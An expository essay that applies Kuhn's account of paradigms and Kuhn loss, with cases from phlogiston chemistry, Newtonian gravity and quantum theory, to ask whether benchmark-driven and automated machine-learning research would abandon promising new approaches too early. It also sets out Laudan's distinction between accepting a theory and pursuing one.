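# New paradigms judged by the old paradigm's benchmarks

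## Paradigms, benchmarks and the argument to be tested

Scientific fields tend to work within a single approach for long periods and, at rare intervals, replace it with another. The best-known account of these changes is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian. Kuhn argued that a new approach often starts out solving fewer of the accepted problems than the one it will replace. This matters for machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs which improve from data, because its researchers come close to choosing what to work on by counting solved problems. They compare methods by their scores on shared tests, and AI systems have begun to run experiments on their own and keep whatever improves the score. The question is whether such research would drop good new approaches before they had time to mature.

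### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Kuhn first used "paradigm" to mean a concrete achievement that a community of scientists takes as its model, striking enough to draw followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was such a model in the eighteenth century. It taught that light consists of material corpuscles, so physicists looked for the pressure that these should exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had not done. Critics complained that Kuhn used the word for too many things. In a 1970 postscript he clarified the term, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* recounts, and distinguished the model achievement from the whole set of commitments around it. In the wider sense, which carries over more easily to other fields, a paradigm is the shared theories, methods, model solutions and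 standards by which a research community works.

Normal science is the research people do once they share a paradigm and have stopped arguing over fundamentals. For example, they measure known quantities more precisely or extend the theory to new cases. Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle has a solution and rules about what counts as one, so failure reflects on the solver. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the Moon's motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, but the community kept it, and in 1750 one member found how to apply it to the Moon.

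A shared paradigm also affects which problems people think are worth attention. Kuhn observed that a community that takes a paradigm for granted accepts as scientific mainly the problems it can assume have solutions. It dismisses others, including some that used to be standard, as metaphysics or as another discipline's business. A field's test questions therefore come largely from whichever approach is dominant at the time.

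An anomaly is a result that contradicts the paradigm's expectations and resists repeated attempts to reconcile it with them. Scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away. When troublesome ones accumulate, or when one casts doubt on equipment that everyday research depends on, the community may lose confidence in the paradigm. Rival proposals multiply, and the community may eventually adopt a new paradigm, a change Kuhn called a scientific revolution. The field can lose explanations it once had in the process, which philosophers call Kuhn loss.

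Kuhn thought that counting solved problems could settle such a contest only if both sides agreed on the list of problems and the standards for solving them, which they never fully do. An early count is also likely to go against the newer side, because a new paradigm has solved only a few problems that its community finds acute and is otherwise "largely a promise of success". Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. For some years the wave theory of light did worse than the corpuscular theory on polarization, a main cause of the crisis in optics. Kuhn chose these cases to make his point, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

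### How benchmarks came to organise machine learning

For its first decades, artificial intelligence had no agreed way to measure progress. In interviews reported in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which asked for no deliverables. Researchers gave demonstrations, and colleagues judged them by eye. One participant recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

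John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had lost patience with this style much earlier. In a 1969 letter, he wrote that the typical speech-recognition project had been "an experience, not an experiment". Mark Liberman writes in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, that the letter drove most American researchers into very limited problems or out of the field. Jelinek's group avoided Pierce's objection by comparing algorithms on the same training and test material. It scored them by computer, using a measure of success it had fixed in advance.

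DARPA took up the idea in the mid-1980s. Koch and Peterson (2024), whose history *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* draws on 45 interviews, trace the scheme to a 1985 proposal by the programme manager Allen Sears. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model built by the firm BBN. Hidden Markov models use statistics to infer the most likely words behind a sequence of sounds, and theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". To general surprise, the statistical model won narrowly. The following year, with five more teams taking part, it beat the rule-based system decisively. Researchers complained that the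 constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, Liberman writes. But the testing also made the field easier to enter and gave DARPA proof of gradual progress that it could use to defend its budget.

A benchmark, then, is a fixed task, dataset and score that people use to compare methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count a public leaderboard as a further component and treat the division of the data into a training set and an evaluation set as essential. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits; the task is to name the digit. Suppose the evaluation set holds n images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ. The score of a model f is its average error:

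R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures the discrepancy between the model's answer and the label. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, R̂ is the share of digits the model gets wrong. R̂ is a good estimate of the error on new images from the same source if the evaluation images played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. A forecast of what a method will achieve after ten more years of work is one such conclusion.

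The format was older than DARPA's contests. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and their rise to popularity to the late 1980s, when machine learning turned back towards recognising patterns in data. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Benjamin Recht credit a graduate student, David Aha, with making the change practical by creating a repository from which anyone could download standard datasets. Competitions spread from speech to computer vision and text retrieval. Over time, according to Koch and Peterson, a record score replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major conferences. They liken the slow fall of the lowest error on a leaderboard to Kuhn's normal science and treat a sudden large drop as the sign of a major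 innovation.

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, asked how far a type of model can act as a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. They found that researchers committed to one type behave much as Kuhn's normal scientists do. They work to extend its reach, look for solutions within it, and may blame its failures on a shortage of data or computing power. But a type of model is a method, not a theory made up of hypotheses, so Kuhn's vocabulary applies to machine learning by analogy, and "approach" is the safest term. The incumbent is the approach in which most of a field currently works. A newcomer is a rival approach that has received far less work. An incumbent benchmark is one whose tasks and score people chose while the incumbent was dominant.

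### Neural networks and kernel methods

Two approaches to learning from examples are the main test case. Both can take images labelled, say, +1 for "this is a seven" and −1 for "this is not", and produce a rule for labelling new images. They differ in what determines which aspects of an image matter.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ. With one intermediate or "hidden" layer the output is

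f(x) = v · σ(Wx)

where W holds the weights into the hidden layer and v the weights out of it. Each row of W determines a feature, that is, a pattern in the image to which one hidden unit responds. Training starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. The computer works out how the total error L on the training examples would change with each weight and moves all the weights, written together as θ, a small step η downhill, over and over:

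θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized in 1986, computes the gradient ∇L efficiently through all the layers. Because the steps change W as well as v, the network learns its own features. But the error surface has many local minima, so two runs from different starting weights can end in different places, with no guarantee that either is the best. Koch and Peterson describe training these networks in the early 2000s as a matter of fiddling and repeated attempts.

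A kernel method leaves the choice of features to the designer, who picks a similarity function, the kernel k, before training begins. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, labels a new image by comparing it with the training images:

f(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b)

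Training has only to find the offset b and the weights αᵢ, which express how much each training example counts. Many of the weights usually come out as zero, and the examples that keep a positive weight are the support vectors. To find the weights, the computer maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, where the constant C limits the influence of any one example. This looks more forbidding than gradient descent on a network but is much better behaved. The problem is convex, which means that it has a single best value and no inferior hollow in which a solver could get stuck. Two laboratories with the same data, kernel and settings will get the same answer.

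In the mid-1990s this combination of good scores and mathematical guarantees made support vector machines very popular, and interest in neural networks declined. Neural networks were the older approach, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was already promoting in the 1950s. Here "newcomer" means the approach with less work behind it, rather than the younger one, so which of the two is the newcomer depends on the year.

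According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most of the field regarded deep networks, those with many layers, as impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. Opinion changed in 2012, when a deep network achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers who gave their views in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept deep networks. A good score on a familiar benchmark can evidently win acceptance for an approach, but it is harder to say what happens to the approach before it has such a score.

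### The pruning argument

In automated research, an AI system called a research agent chooses, runs and evaluates experiments with little human direction. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* describes a small example, the program autoresearch by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model and runs the training for exactly five minutes. It judges each edit by one number, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. If this number falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

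Critics of benchmarks had a related worry about human researchers. When a record score is what counts, Koch and Peterson argue, the safest career choice is to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. *Position* (2026) complains that machine learning judges work by benchmark numbers when it should judge it by ideas. A research agent has no career to protect, but a rule that keeps only what improves the score could have the same effect, and at a much faster pace. Call it pruning when work on an approach ends because its current score is low. The pruning argument then runs as follows:

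1. Newcomers usually start behind on the problems the incumbent already solves.
2. Some would later overtake it.
3. Early scores on incumbent benchmarks do not tell these from the rest.
4. Automated research directs effort by those scores.
5. Nothing else would keep the low scorers alive.

Conclusion: automated research steered by existing benchmarks would end promising newcomers before they mature.

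Because the first premise is about what usually happens, refuting it would take a historical record with many newcomers that led from the start, not just one. Kuhn gives two possible examples. Planck's radiation law and Bohr's model of the atom quickly persuaded many physicists by their numerical success, although they created more problems than they solved across physics as a whole. The 1987 speech contest may be another example, but hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s and had long lacked the computing power and data they needed.

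Evidence on the second premise is harder to find, because an approach that everyone abandoned has no later scores to inspect. Repeated cases of low-scoring new approaches that never caught up despite long, serious work would count against the premise. If that were the normal outcome, abandoning low-scoring approaches would do little harm.

For the third premise, it matters whether one looks at the level of early scores or their rate of improvement. Dotan and Milli sketch two models, one of which does better with little data and the other with a great deal. Somebody who tests both on a single small dataset will choose wrongly, but testing them on several sizes may show the gap closing. The premise fails if either measure predicts the later winners well enough to guide how effort is rationed.

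The fourth would be false of agents that followed another guide, such as human instructions or a rule that reserves part of the computing budget for untried approaches. The argument also concerns whole approaches, whereas Karpathy's loop discards single edits to a file. An agent could reject hundreds of edits within an approach without anyone abandoning the approach.

Almost any source of support for a new paradigm other than benchmark scores would count against the fifth premise. According to Koch and Peterson, peer review and formal theory in the 1990s and 2000s rewarded qualities besides accuracy, such as simplicity and data efficiency, and several families of models flourished side by side. Support might also come from a niche where the new paradigm already works well, or from a funder willing to wait. It need not be large, since a few stubborn researchers can keep an approach going for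 years.

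## Explanations lost when a paradigm is replaced

The first premise of the pruning argument, that new approaches usually start behind, is about their early days. Kuhn loss affects approaches that have already replaced their predecessors, and it may last for generations. If it does, some of a new approach's failures on the old one's problems are not signs of immaturity, and more work may not fix them.

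### What Kuhn loss is

A Kuhn loss is a phenomenon that researchers thought the old paradigm explained and that the new one does not explain. The old explanation need not have been true, as long as the community accepted it. Kuhn described such losses in the ninth chapter of *Structure*, though not under that name.

Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, uses the term more broadly, to mean the discarding of beliefs that used to be standard. By that definition, every revolution involves losses. For example, nobody can adopt Copernicus's astronomy and still believe that the Earth stands still. Under the narrower definition, it takes historical research to find out how often losses occur and how serious they are.

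Kuhn thought scientists would accept only limited losses. They measure achievement in solved problems, so they are reluctant to reopen many of them at once. According to Kuhn, a new paradigm has to seem able to resolve some well-known problem that nothing else can, and to keep a relatively large part of the problem-solving ability that earlier work built up. He was more specific in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. There he wrote that a scientific community will seldom or never embrace a theory that does not solve all or almost all of the numerical puzzles its predecessor handled, but will occasionally, with reluctance, give up explanatory power. Kuhn called this only an impression and added that almost nothing was known about what scientists will sacrifice for the gains of a new theory.

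The old quantum theory, which physicists used from about 1913 to 1925, is an awkward case for this rule. It allowed the electrons in an atom only certain orbits, and it did very well with spectral lines, the frequencies of light that atoms emit. *Kuhn Losses Regained* (Midwinter and Janssen, 2012) describes two things that physicists lost by adopting it. One concerned dispersion, the way a material bends light of different frequencies by different amounts. The bending normally increases with frequency, but in some ranges it decreases. Classical theories correctly placed these ranges around the frequencies that the material absorbs. The theories that Arnold Sommerfeld and others built on Bohr's atom placed them around the frequencies at which the electrons circle, which are usually quite different. The experimental evidence against this had been clear all along, but supporters tended to ignore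 it. Bohr himself raised it as a serious objection, and Hendrik Kramers recovered the classical result in 1924.

The other loss concerned how strongly a gas such as hydrogen chloride responds to an electric field. The formula for this response contains a constant, C, which classical physics put at 1/3 for almost any model of the molecule. Wolfgang Pauli calculated 1.54 using the old quantum theory in 1921, and Linus Pauling calculated 4.57 using a variant of the theory in a 1926 paper. The new quantum mechanics restored 1/3 that same year. Pauli had reported his value without alarm. No measurement at the time could rule it out, and most physicists were busy with spectra. John Van Vleck took the return of 1/3 as a strong argument for quantum mechanics, and in a 1963 interview he called the intermediate values "wonderful nonsense". The interviewer was his former doctoral student Thomas Kuhn,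 who never used the case as an example, as far as Midwinter and Janssen know.

A community can therefore work for years with a theory that gets a measured quantity wrong, provided the theory succeeds on the problems most of its members are studying. This does not quite refute Kuhn's rule, because physicists gave up the old quantum theory fairly soon, and "embrace" may be too strong a word for Bohr's attitude when he was pointing out the theory's faults. The constant C is a different difficulty. For years nobody regarded the change as a loss, because nobody had a measurement that could count against it, so a benchmark compiled in 1921 would not have included C.

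### Four ways for an explanation to go missing

Several different things can happen to an old explanation, and they do not all affect a newcomer's score in the same way.

In the mildest case, a new paradigm cannot at first explain something the old one could, but later work supplies the explanation. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen. Until chemists discovered the composition of water, the burning of hydrogen was a strong argument for phlogiston. Kuhn notes that even after the oxygen theory had won, it could not explain how chemists obtained a combustible gas from carbon. William Cruickshank explained this around 1800 by identifying the gas as carbon monoxide, a compound of carbon and oxygen.

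A loss would be permanent if the old paradigm explained a real phenomenon that the new one never explains. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because an explanation could still come later. The two losses examined below lasted for decades or longer and then ended.

Sometimes researchers decide that a question the new theory leaves unanswered was misconceived. Many of James Clerk Maxwell's most capable contemporaries tried to design a mechanical ether, the material medium through which they believed light waves must travel. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gave no account of such a medium and made one harder to give, so many physicists rejected it at first. In the early twentieth century, physicists stopped trying to design an ether and no longer saw its absence from the theory as a fault.

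A community may also lose a standard for judging answers or a method for finding them. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers wanted explanations in terms of the size, shape and motion of particles. Molière ridiculed a doctor who explained that opium causes sleep through its "dormitive potency", and scientists of the time preferred to suppose that round opium particles soothed the nerves. Isaac Newton's gravity, an attraction inherent in matter, violated this standard. But by the 1740s, students of electricity could speak of an attractive "virtue" without ridicule. Kuhn insisted that the standards had changed without rising or falling. The mathematical guarantees that machine learning researchers gave up along with kernel methods may be a similar loss.

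It is often impossible to tell at the time which of these has happened, since a question that one generation dismisses may turn out to have an answer. The old paradigm's benchmark does not separate the cases either, because a problem counts as a failure whether the new paradigm's supporters have yet to solve it, will never solve it, or regard it as nonsense. But the loss of a standard may not affect the score at all, since checking answers against a key does not show how anyone reached them.

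### Why metals resemble one another

Metals are shiny, conduct heat and can be hammered into shape, whereas their ores look like assorted stones and earths. Phlogiston chemists explained this by proposing that each metal was a compound of phlogiston and a different earth. The ores differed because their earths differed, while the metals shared properties because they all contained phlogiston.

The theory was useful at the furnace too. A metal that burned to a powder, or calx, had lost its phlogiston. To get the metal back, the chemist had to return the phlogiston by heating the calx with something rich in it, such as charcoal, oil or fat. Georg Ernst Stahl, who developed the theory, could in this way put metals together from what he took to be their parts. Lavoisier reversed the composition:

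Stahl: calx + phlogiston → metal

Lavoisier: calx − oxygen → metal

In Lavoisier's chemistry, the metal is the simple substance and the calx is the compound. This explained why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. But iron, tin and gold were now separate elements with no ingredient in common, and the theory did not explain why they were alike. In response, chemists stopped demanding an explanation. According to Kuhn, during much of the nineteenth century a chemical theory could fail to explain the qualities of compounds without anyone considering this a fault.

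Quantum mechanics eventually explained why metals resemble one another. A metal's outermost electrons spread through the whole solid instead of staying with individual atoms. They carry heat and current, reflect light, and bind the atoms in a way that lets layers slide past each other without the metal breaking. The phlogiston chemists were right that metals are alike because of something they share, but wrong about what it was. About 140 years passed between Lavoisier's textbook of 1789 and the first quantum theories of metals in the late 1920s. For most of that time chemists treated the question as outside their subject, so someone judging the case in 1850 would have classified it differently from someone judging it today.

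Not everyone agrees that this was a loss. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, reports an objection by Veli Verronen, who denied that phlogiston chemistry was mature science. If it was not, the episode is not evidence of what happens when one mature paradigm replaces another. Vihalemm regards phlogiston theory as chemistry's first genuine paradigm, but he too denies the loss. In his view, the scientific part of the theory was its scheme of two opposite reactions, one removing phlogiston and the other restoring it, which chemists now call oxidation and reduction. Lavoisier continued this work with more accurate physical measurements. The older idea of phlogiston as a "principle" that confers qualities on bodies did disappear, but Vihalemm assigns it to pre-scientific chemistry.

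This defence depends on deciding afterwards which of the old answers were scientific. The case meets the definition because the likeness of metals was a real phenomenon, and chemists had an accepted explanation of it and then went more than a century without one. Verronen's objection does limit how far the case generalises to modern fields, where paradigms are better developed.

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang argues that historians and philosophers have played down what Lavoisier's theory could not explain. Lavoisier thought that the heat of a fire came from oxygen gas, which released a fluid called caloric when it combined with the burning body. But gunpowder burns without any surrounding oxygen gas, and burning carbon gives off heat although its product is also a gas. Lavoisier also thought that oxygen made acids acidic. He was confident that better techniques would one day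 extract oxygen from muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, which contains none.

Chlorine shows what chemists could lose by following Lavoisier too closely. Carl Wilhelm Scheele described the gas in 1774, having made it from muriatic (hydrochloric) acid and a manganese mineral. He took it to be the acid without its phlogiston, while Lavoisier's followers maintained that it was the acid with oxygen added. If phlogiston here means hydrogen, Scheele was right about the composition, because removing the hydrogen from hydrochloric acid leaves chlorine. Chemists did not generally recognise chlorine as an element until after Humphry Davy's work of 1810. Lavoisier's side also dismissed many odd observations by Scheele and Joseph Priestley. Henry Cavendish wrote in 1784 that phlogiston explained the phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Chang thinks it is still hard to say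 which theory explained more, since there is no agreed way to combine success on many different phenomena into one index.

The best case against this view is Philip Kitcher's, which Chang sets out before answering. Burning adds weight, so something must join the burning body. The phlogiston chemist Richard Kirwan accepted this but tried to keep phlogiston by supposing that a calx contained water or "fixed air", the gas now called carbon dioxide. However, a calx yielded fixed air only if it had carbon impurities, and Kirwan eventually gave up. Chang answers that Cavendish's version of the theory avoided these contradictions. He may be right about Cavendish, but the evidence about weights still gave chemists a good reason to prefer Lavoisier's theory, and the theory's faults do not establish that they were wrong to do so. Chang's better-supported point is that an informed chemist in the mid-1780s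 could honestly deny that Lavoisier's theory was ahead.

### Why the planets circle the same way

All the planets travel round the Sun in the same direction, in orbits tilted by no more than about seven degrees from the Earth's. René Descartes explained this in the 1640s. He proposed that space was full of fine matter, which turned around the Sun in a huge vortex and carried the planets along, as a whirlpool carries pieces of wood. Bodies in one whirlpool all go round in the same direction, at roughly the same level.

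Newton did away with the whirlpool. In his *Principia* of 1687, every pair of bodies attracts with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This determines how a planet's path curves, but it does not favour one direction over the other. If Mars turned round tomorrow and went back the way it came, it would still obey the law, and so would a planet whose orbit stood at right angles to all the others. The common direction and plane had become facts about how the solar system began, and Newton's theory did not cover that. In the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition in 1713, he credited the arrangement to an intelligent creator.

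Newton still had good reasons for giving up vortices. Johannes Kepler had found that the time T a planet takes to go round the Sun grows with its distance r as r^(3/2). Newton calculated that in a fluid set turning by a rotating sphere, T would grow as r². Saturn is about nine and a half times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Kepler's rule correctly gives it a year of about 29 Earth years, while the vortex rule gives about 90. Comets were another difficulty, because they cross the solar system at all angles and some travel against the supposed current. Newton's theory fit the measurements but lacked Descartes's explanation of a striking pattern, an outcome consistent with Kuhn's later rule.

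Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 suggested how to recover the explanation. In the modern version, a cloud of gas and dust contracts under its own gravity and turns faster as it shrinks. Collisions cancel out the material's up-and-down motions but not its overall rotation, so the cloud flattens into a disc, and the planets that form in it share its plane and direction. Astronomers have since photographed such discs around young stars. They recovered the explanation without bringing back vortices, by applying Newton's laws to a question about origins that Newton had not treated as a problem in mechanics.

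Vortices had also explained what pushes the planets, whereas Newton's theory relied on an attraction across empty space, with nothing to transmit it. Many of his contemporaries thought this was a poor explanation. Some searched for a mechanism and others rejected the theory. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone had accepted attraction as simply a property of matter and rejected the question of what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Charles-Augustin de Coulomb proposed his law of electrical attraction, which also lacked a mechanism, its similarity to Newton's counted in its favour. Albert Einstein's general relativity explained gravitational attraction in the twentieth century, and Kuhn saw this as a partial return to the standards of Newton's predecessors.

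### Counting solved puzzles

Suppose researchers in an old paradigm compile a benchmark of 100 puzzles and solve 80 of them. Researchers in a new paradigm solve 50 of those 80 and none of the other 20. They also solve 60 puzzles that nobody in the old paradigm posed.

| Puzzles solved | Old paradigm | New paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| On the benchmark | 80 | 50 |
| Outside the benchmark | 0 | 60 |
| Altogether | 80 | 110 |

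The new paradigm has 30 Kuhn losses and solves 30 more puzzles in total, but the benchmark reads 80 to 50. Any score built from the old puzzles alone will miss the gain. Such a score has the form

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀

where sᵢ is 1 if the researchers solve puzzle i and 0 if they do not, and wᵢ is the weight of that puzzle, which cannot be negative. The 60 new solutions do not appear in the sum. If there were 6,000 of them, S would be the same. Changing the weights does not help the newcomer either, because the incumbent has also solved every benchmark puzzle that the newcomer has.

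If 10 of the newcomer's 50 solutions are instead to puzzles the incumbent had failed to solve, the example is more like the revolutions Kuhn described, which begin with such failures. The benchmark score is still 80 to 50, but the newcomer has kept only 40 of the old solutions and lost the other 40. It would score higher than the incumbent if the 10 new solutions were given enough weight. The totals alone don't show the larger loss or the solutions that might matter most.

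A benchmark compiled by the newcomers would be just as misleading. If it contained the 60 puzzles they have solved and 40 they have not, they would win 60 to 0, because the incumbent's researchers never tried these puzzles, and the score would not reveal the Kuhn losses. Pooling the two benchmarks looks fairer and gives the newcomers a lead of 110 to 80, but the result depends on how many puzzles each side contributes. If the newcomers contribute m puzzles, a number that no fact about nature determines, and solve 60 per cent of them, their total is 50 + 0.6m, which exceeds 80 only if m is greater than 50.

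A count of 110 to 80 does not prove the new paradigm better, because there is no definite way to count puzzles. The likeness of metals could be one puzzle, or their shine and their malleability could be two. If each of the 30 lost puzzles in the first version of the example counts as two, the totals become 110 to 110. Kuhn thought that debates between paradigms always come down to which problems it is more significant to have solved. The point about the incumbent benchmark still holds whatever the totals, because it requires only that some puzzle worth solving lies outside the list.

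The rivals' disagreement about which problems belong on the list is part of what Kuhn meant by incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between paradigms. If the newcomers dismiss the 30 lost puzzles as misconceived, the benchmark shrinks to 70 puzzles, of which both sides have solved 50. The newcomers' deficit disappears even though nobody has solved anything new. Supporters of a hopeless approach could erase their deficit in the same way. The later history of metals and gravity shows the risk of letting either side edit the list alone, since in both cases the victors gave up a question that had an answer.

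Incommensurable paradigms can still be compared. Patton describes Kuhn's retreat to a "local" version of incommensurability, in which a revolution changes the meaning of only a handful of terms. In the example, the two sides still share 50 solutions and 20 failures. The problem is milder still in machine learning, where a neural network and a kernel method can classify the same images and get the same labels wrong. Researchers there argue more about which tests deserve attention than about whether an answer is correct.

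A third difficulty is that a new theory can predict better than the old one while explaining less, as Newton's did for the planets. A benchmark of planetary positions would have favoured Newton and recorded no loss. Descartes would have done better on a test that required an explanation of why the planets all go the same way. Machine-learning benchmarks mostly resemble the test of positions. They compare outputs with an answer key, so a new approach that gave up an explanation but kept all the predictions would lose no points. Kuhn losses of the usual qualitative kind are therefore weak evidence that new paradigms will get low scores.

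### Whether newcomers start behind

Several famous paradigms had serious gaps at the start. When Lavoisier still regarded oxygen as "the air itself entire", he could not explain the many new gases being discovered, and Priestley used this against him to great effect. Copernicus overturned the old explanation of motion on Earth without replacing it. Kuhn wrote that if hard-headed people had judged new paradigms from the start by problem-solving ability alone, "the sciences would experience very few major revolutions".

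New paradigms have a more mixed record when judged on predictions alone. Copernicus's system would only have matched Ptolemy's on a numerical benchmark. Newton's theory predicted better than the vortex theories did. The old quantum theory did better than its predecessor on spectral lines but worse on dispersion, and Lavoisier's chemistry did better on weights than on gases. Of the cases covered so far, only the wave theory of light was clearly worse than its rival on the results that had put its field in crisis.

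There is therefore good evidence that new paradigms usually fail on some problems the old paradigm has solved. The pruning argument depends on their usually getting a lower total score on a test of predictions, which has much less support. Evidence for that has to come from fields that keep such scores.

The weaker reading still matters, because some rules for choosing theories are stricter than comparing totals. Laudan (1997), in *How about Bust?*, proposed that scientists should accept a theory only if it has passed tests that no known rival has passed and has failed no test that a rival has passed. In the puzzle example, neither paradigm qualifies, since each has solved something the other has not. The rule concerns which theory to accept and leaves open which to work on. Applied to the question of why metals are alike, it would have delayed acceptance of Lavoisier's chemistry until the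 1920s.

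## Accepting a theory and judging it worth pursuing

Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), twenty years before he proposed his strict rule for accepting theories, that choosing what to work on is a separate decision with its own standard. Accepting a theory, in his sense, means treating it as if it were true. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives the examples of relying on a theory to design a measuring device or to decide whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer in a trial. Accepting a method means treating it as the one to use now. Pursuing a theory or method means working on it, whether or not one accepts it.

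Many nineteenth-century chemists worked on John Dalton's atomic theory even though they were reluctant to accept it. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) describes how Jöns Jacob Berzelius worked extensively on atomic weights while also setting out the theory's difficulties in full. He was trying to find out whether chemists should accept it.

Laudan needed the distinction to solve the problem of innovation. A new theory has had less testing and development than its established rival, so demanding standards of acceptance will count against it. If scientists worked only on theories that met those standards, nobody would develop a new theory far enough to meet them. With a separate standard for pursuit, a scientist can accept the old theory and work full-time on the new one without contradiction.

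In 1990, Philip Kitcher doubted that a scientist working alone would have good reason to accept one theory but pursue another. He argued that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the best-supported theory, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. In his view, working on a worse theory makes sense only when colleagues are already working on the better one. Nyrup answers that reliably testing a false theory produces a true belief, that the theory is false. A well-supported theory may also have few discoveries left in it. This reply works for tests, but Nyrup grants that Kitcher's claim is more plausible when someone uses a doubtful theory as a tool for solving another problem.

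### Waiting for a young theory to improve

Kuhn had made a similar point before Laudan, though without separating the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it. In *Structure* he wrote that the choice between paradigms "must be based less on past achievement than on future promise". An early convert knows only that the old paradigm has failed on a few problems, and has to trust the new one to solve many. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, find two phases in his account. At first a few supporters take up the new paradigm on a hunch, or because they find it beautiful, and Kuhn admitted that they are often wrong. If they persist, they may develop it until they have arguments that can persuade their colleagues. Kuhn wrote of these people as "embracing" a paradigm in defiance of the evidence, which sounds much less unreasonable if they are only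 deciding what to work on.

Kuhn also thought it useful that scientists disagree about whether a new theory is worth pursuing. In a 1977 essay he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria that scientists share but interpret and weigh differently. If everyone applied the same low standard, the whole field would pursue each attractive idea and never give the old paradigm time to respond, while if that standard were high, nobody would try anything new. A benchmark that a whole field uses is close to such a uniform standard.

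The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter a "budding" research programme for a while from a powerful established rival. He used "research programme" to mean a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions and a plan for dealing with difficulties. He judged a programme progressive if changes to it led to new predictions and some of these proved correct. He judged it degenerating if its supporters only changed it to fit results they already had. He also insisted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, that degenerating programmes can sometimes recover.

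In his 1970 essay *Consolations for the Specialist*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that such standards have practical force only with a time limit. An apparent decline may be the start of a long advance, so without a limit the standards rule nothing out. But any limit invites the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos conceded that scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record, but he thought journals should refuse its papers and foundations should refuse it money. Since most research needs money, that would end many programmes anyway. Nyrup objects that if a possible comeback is a good reason for a scientist to continue, it is also a reason for a funder to pay.

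Two other philosophers, Alan Musgrave and Philip Quinn, answered with everyday comparisons. A traveller choosing between a road that is usually clear and one that is often blocked has good reason to take the clear one, even though an avalanche could block either. A hunter who kills his target only half the time should hunt rabbits rather than tigers, however valuable a tiger's skin, because a wounded tiger is dangerous. So uncertainty about the future does not make every choice equally good. But the traveller and the hunter know their odds from experience, which a funder considering an unfamiliar approach lacks. The practical answer to Feyerabend's question is that each further year of waiting uses money that could support something else, so whether to fund another year depends on what it is likely to bring.

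### Problems solved and the rate of solving them

Laudan argued that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, weighted by their importance. But he wrote that it is always rational to pursue an approach that is making progress faster than its rivals.

| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved five years ago | 80 | 10 |
| Solved now | 82 | 30 |
| New solutions per year | 0.4 | 4 |

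By Laudan's standards, scientists should accept the incumbent because it has solved 52 more problems, but they may rationally pursue the newcomer because it is solving them ten times as fast. A company that needs a working product next month should use the incumbent, while a student choosing a thesis topic might well prefer the newcomer. If both rates continued, the newcomer would catch up in about 14 years, when each had solved about 88 problems.

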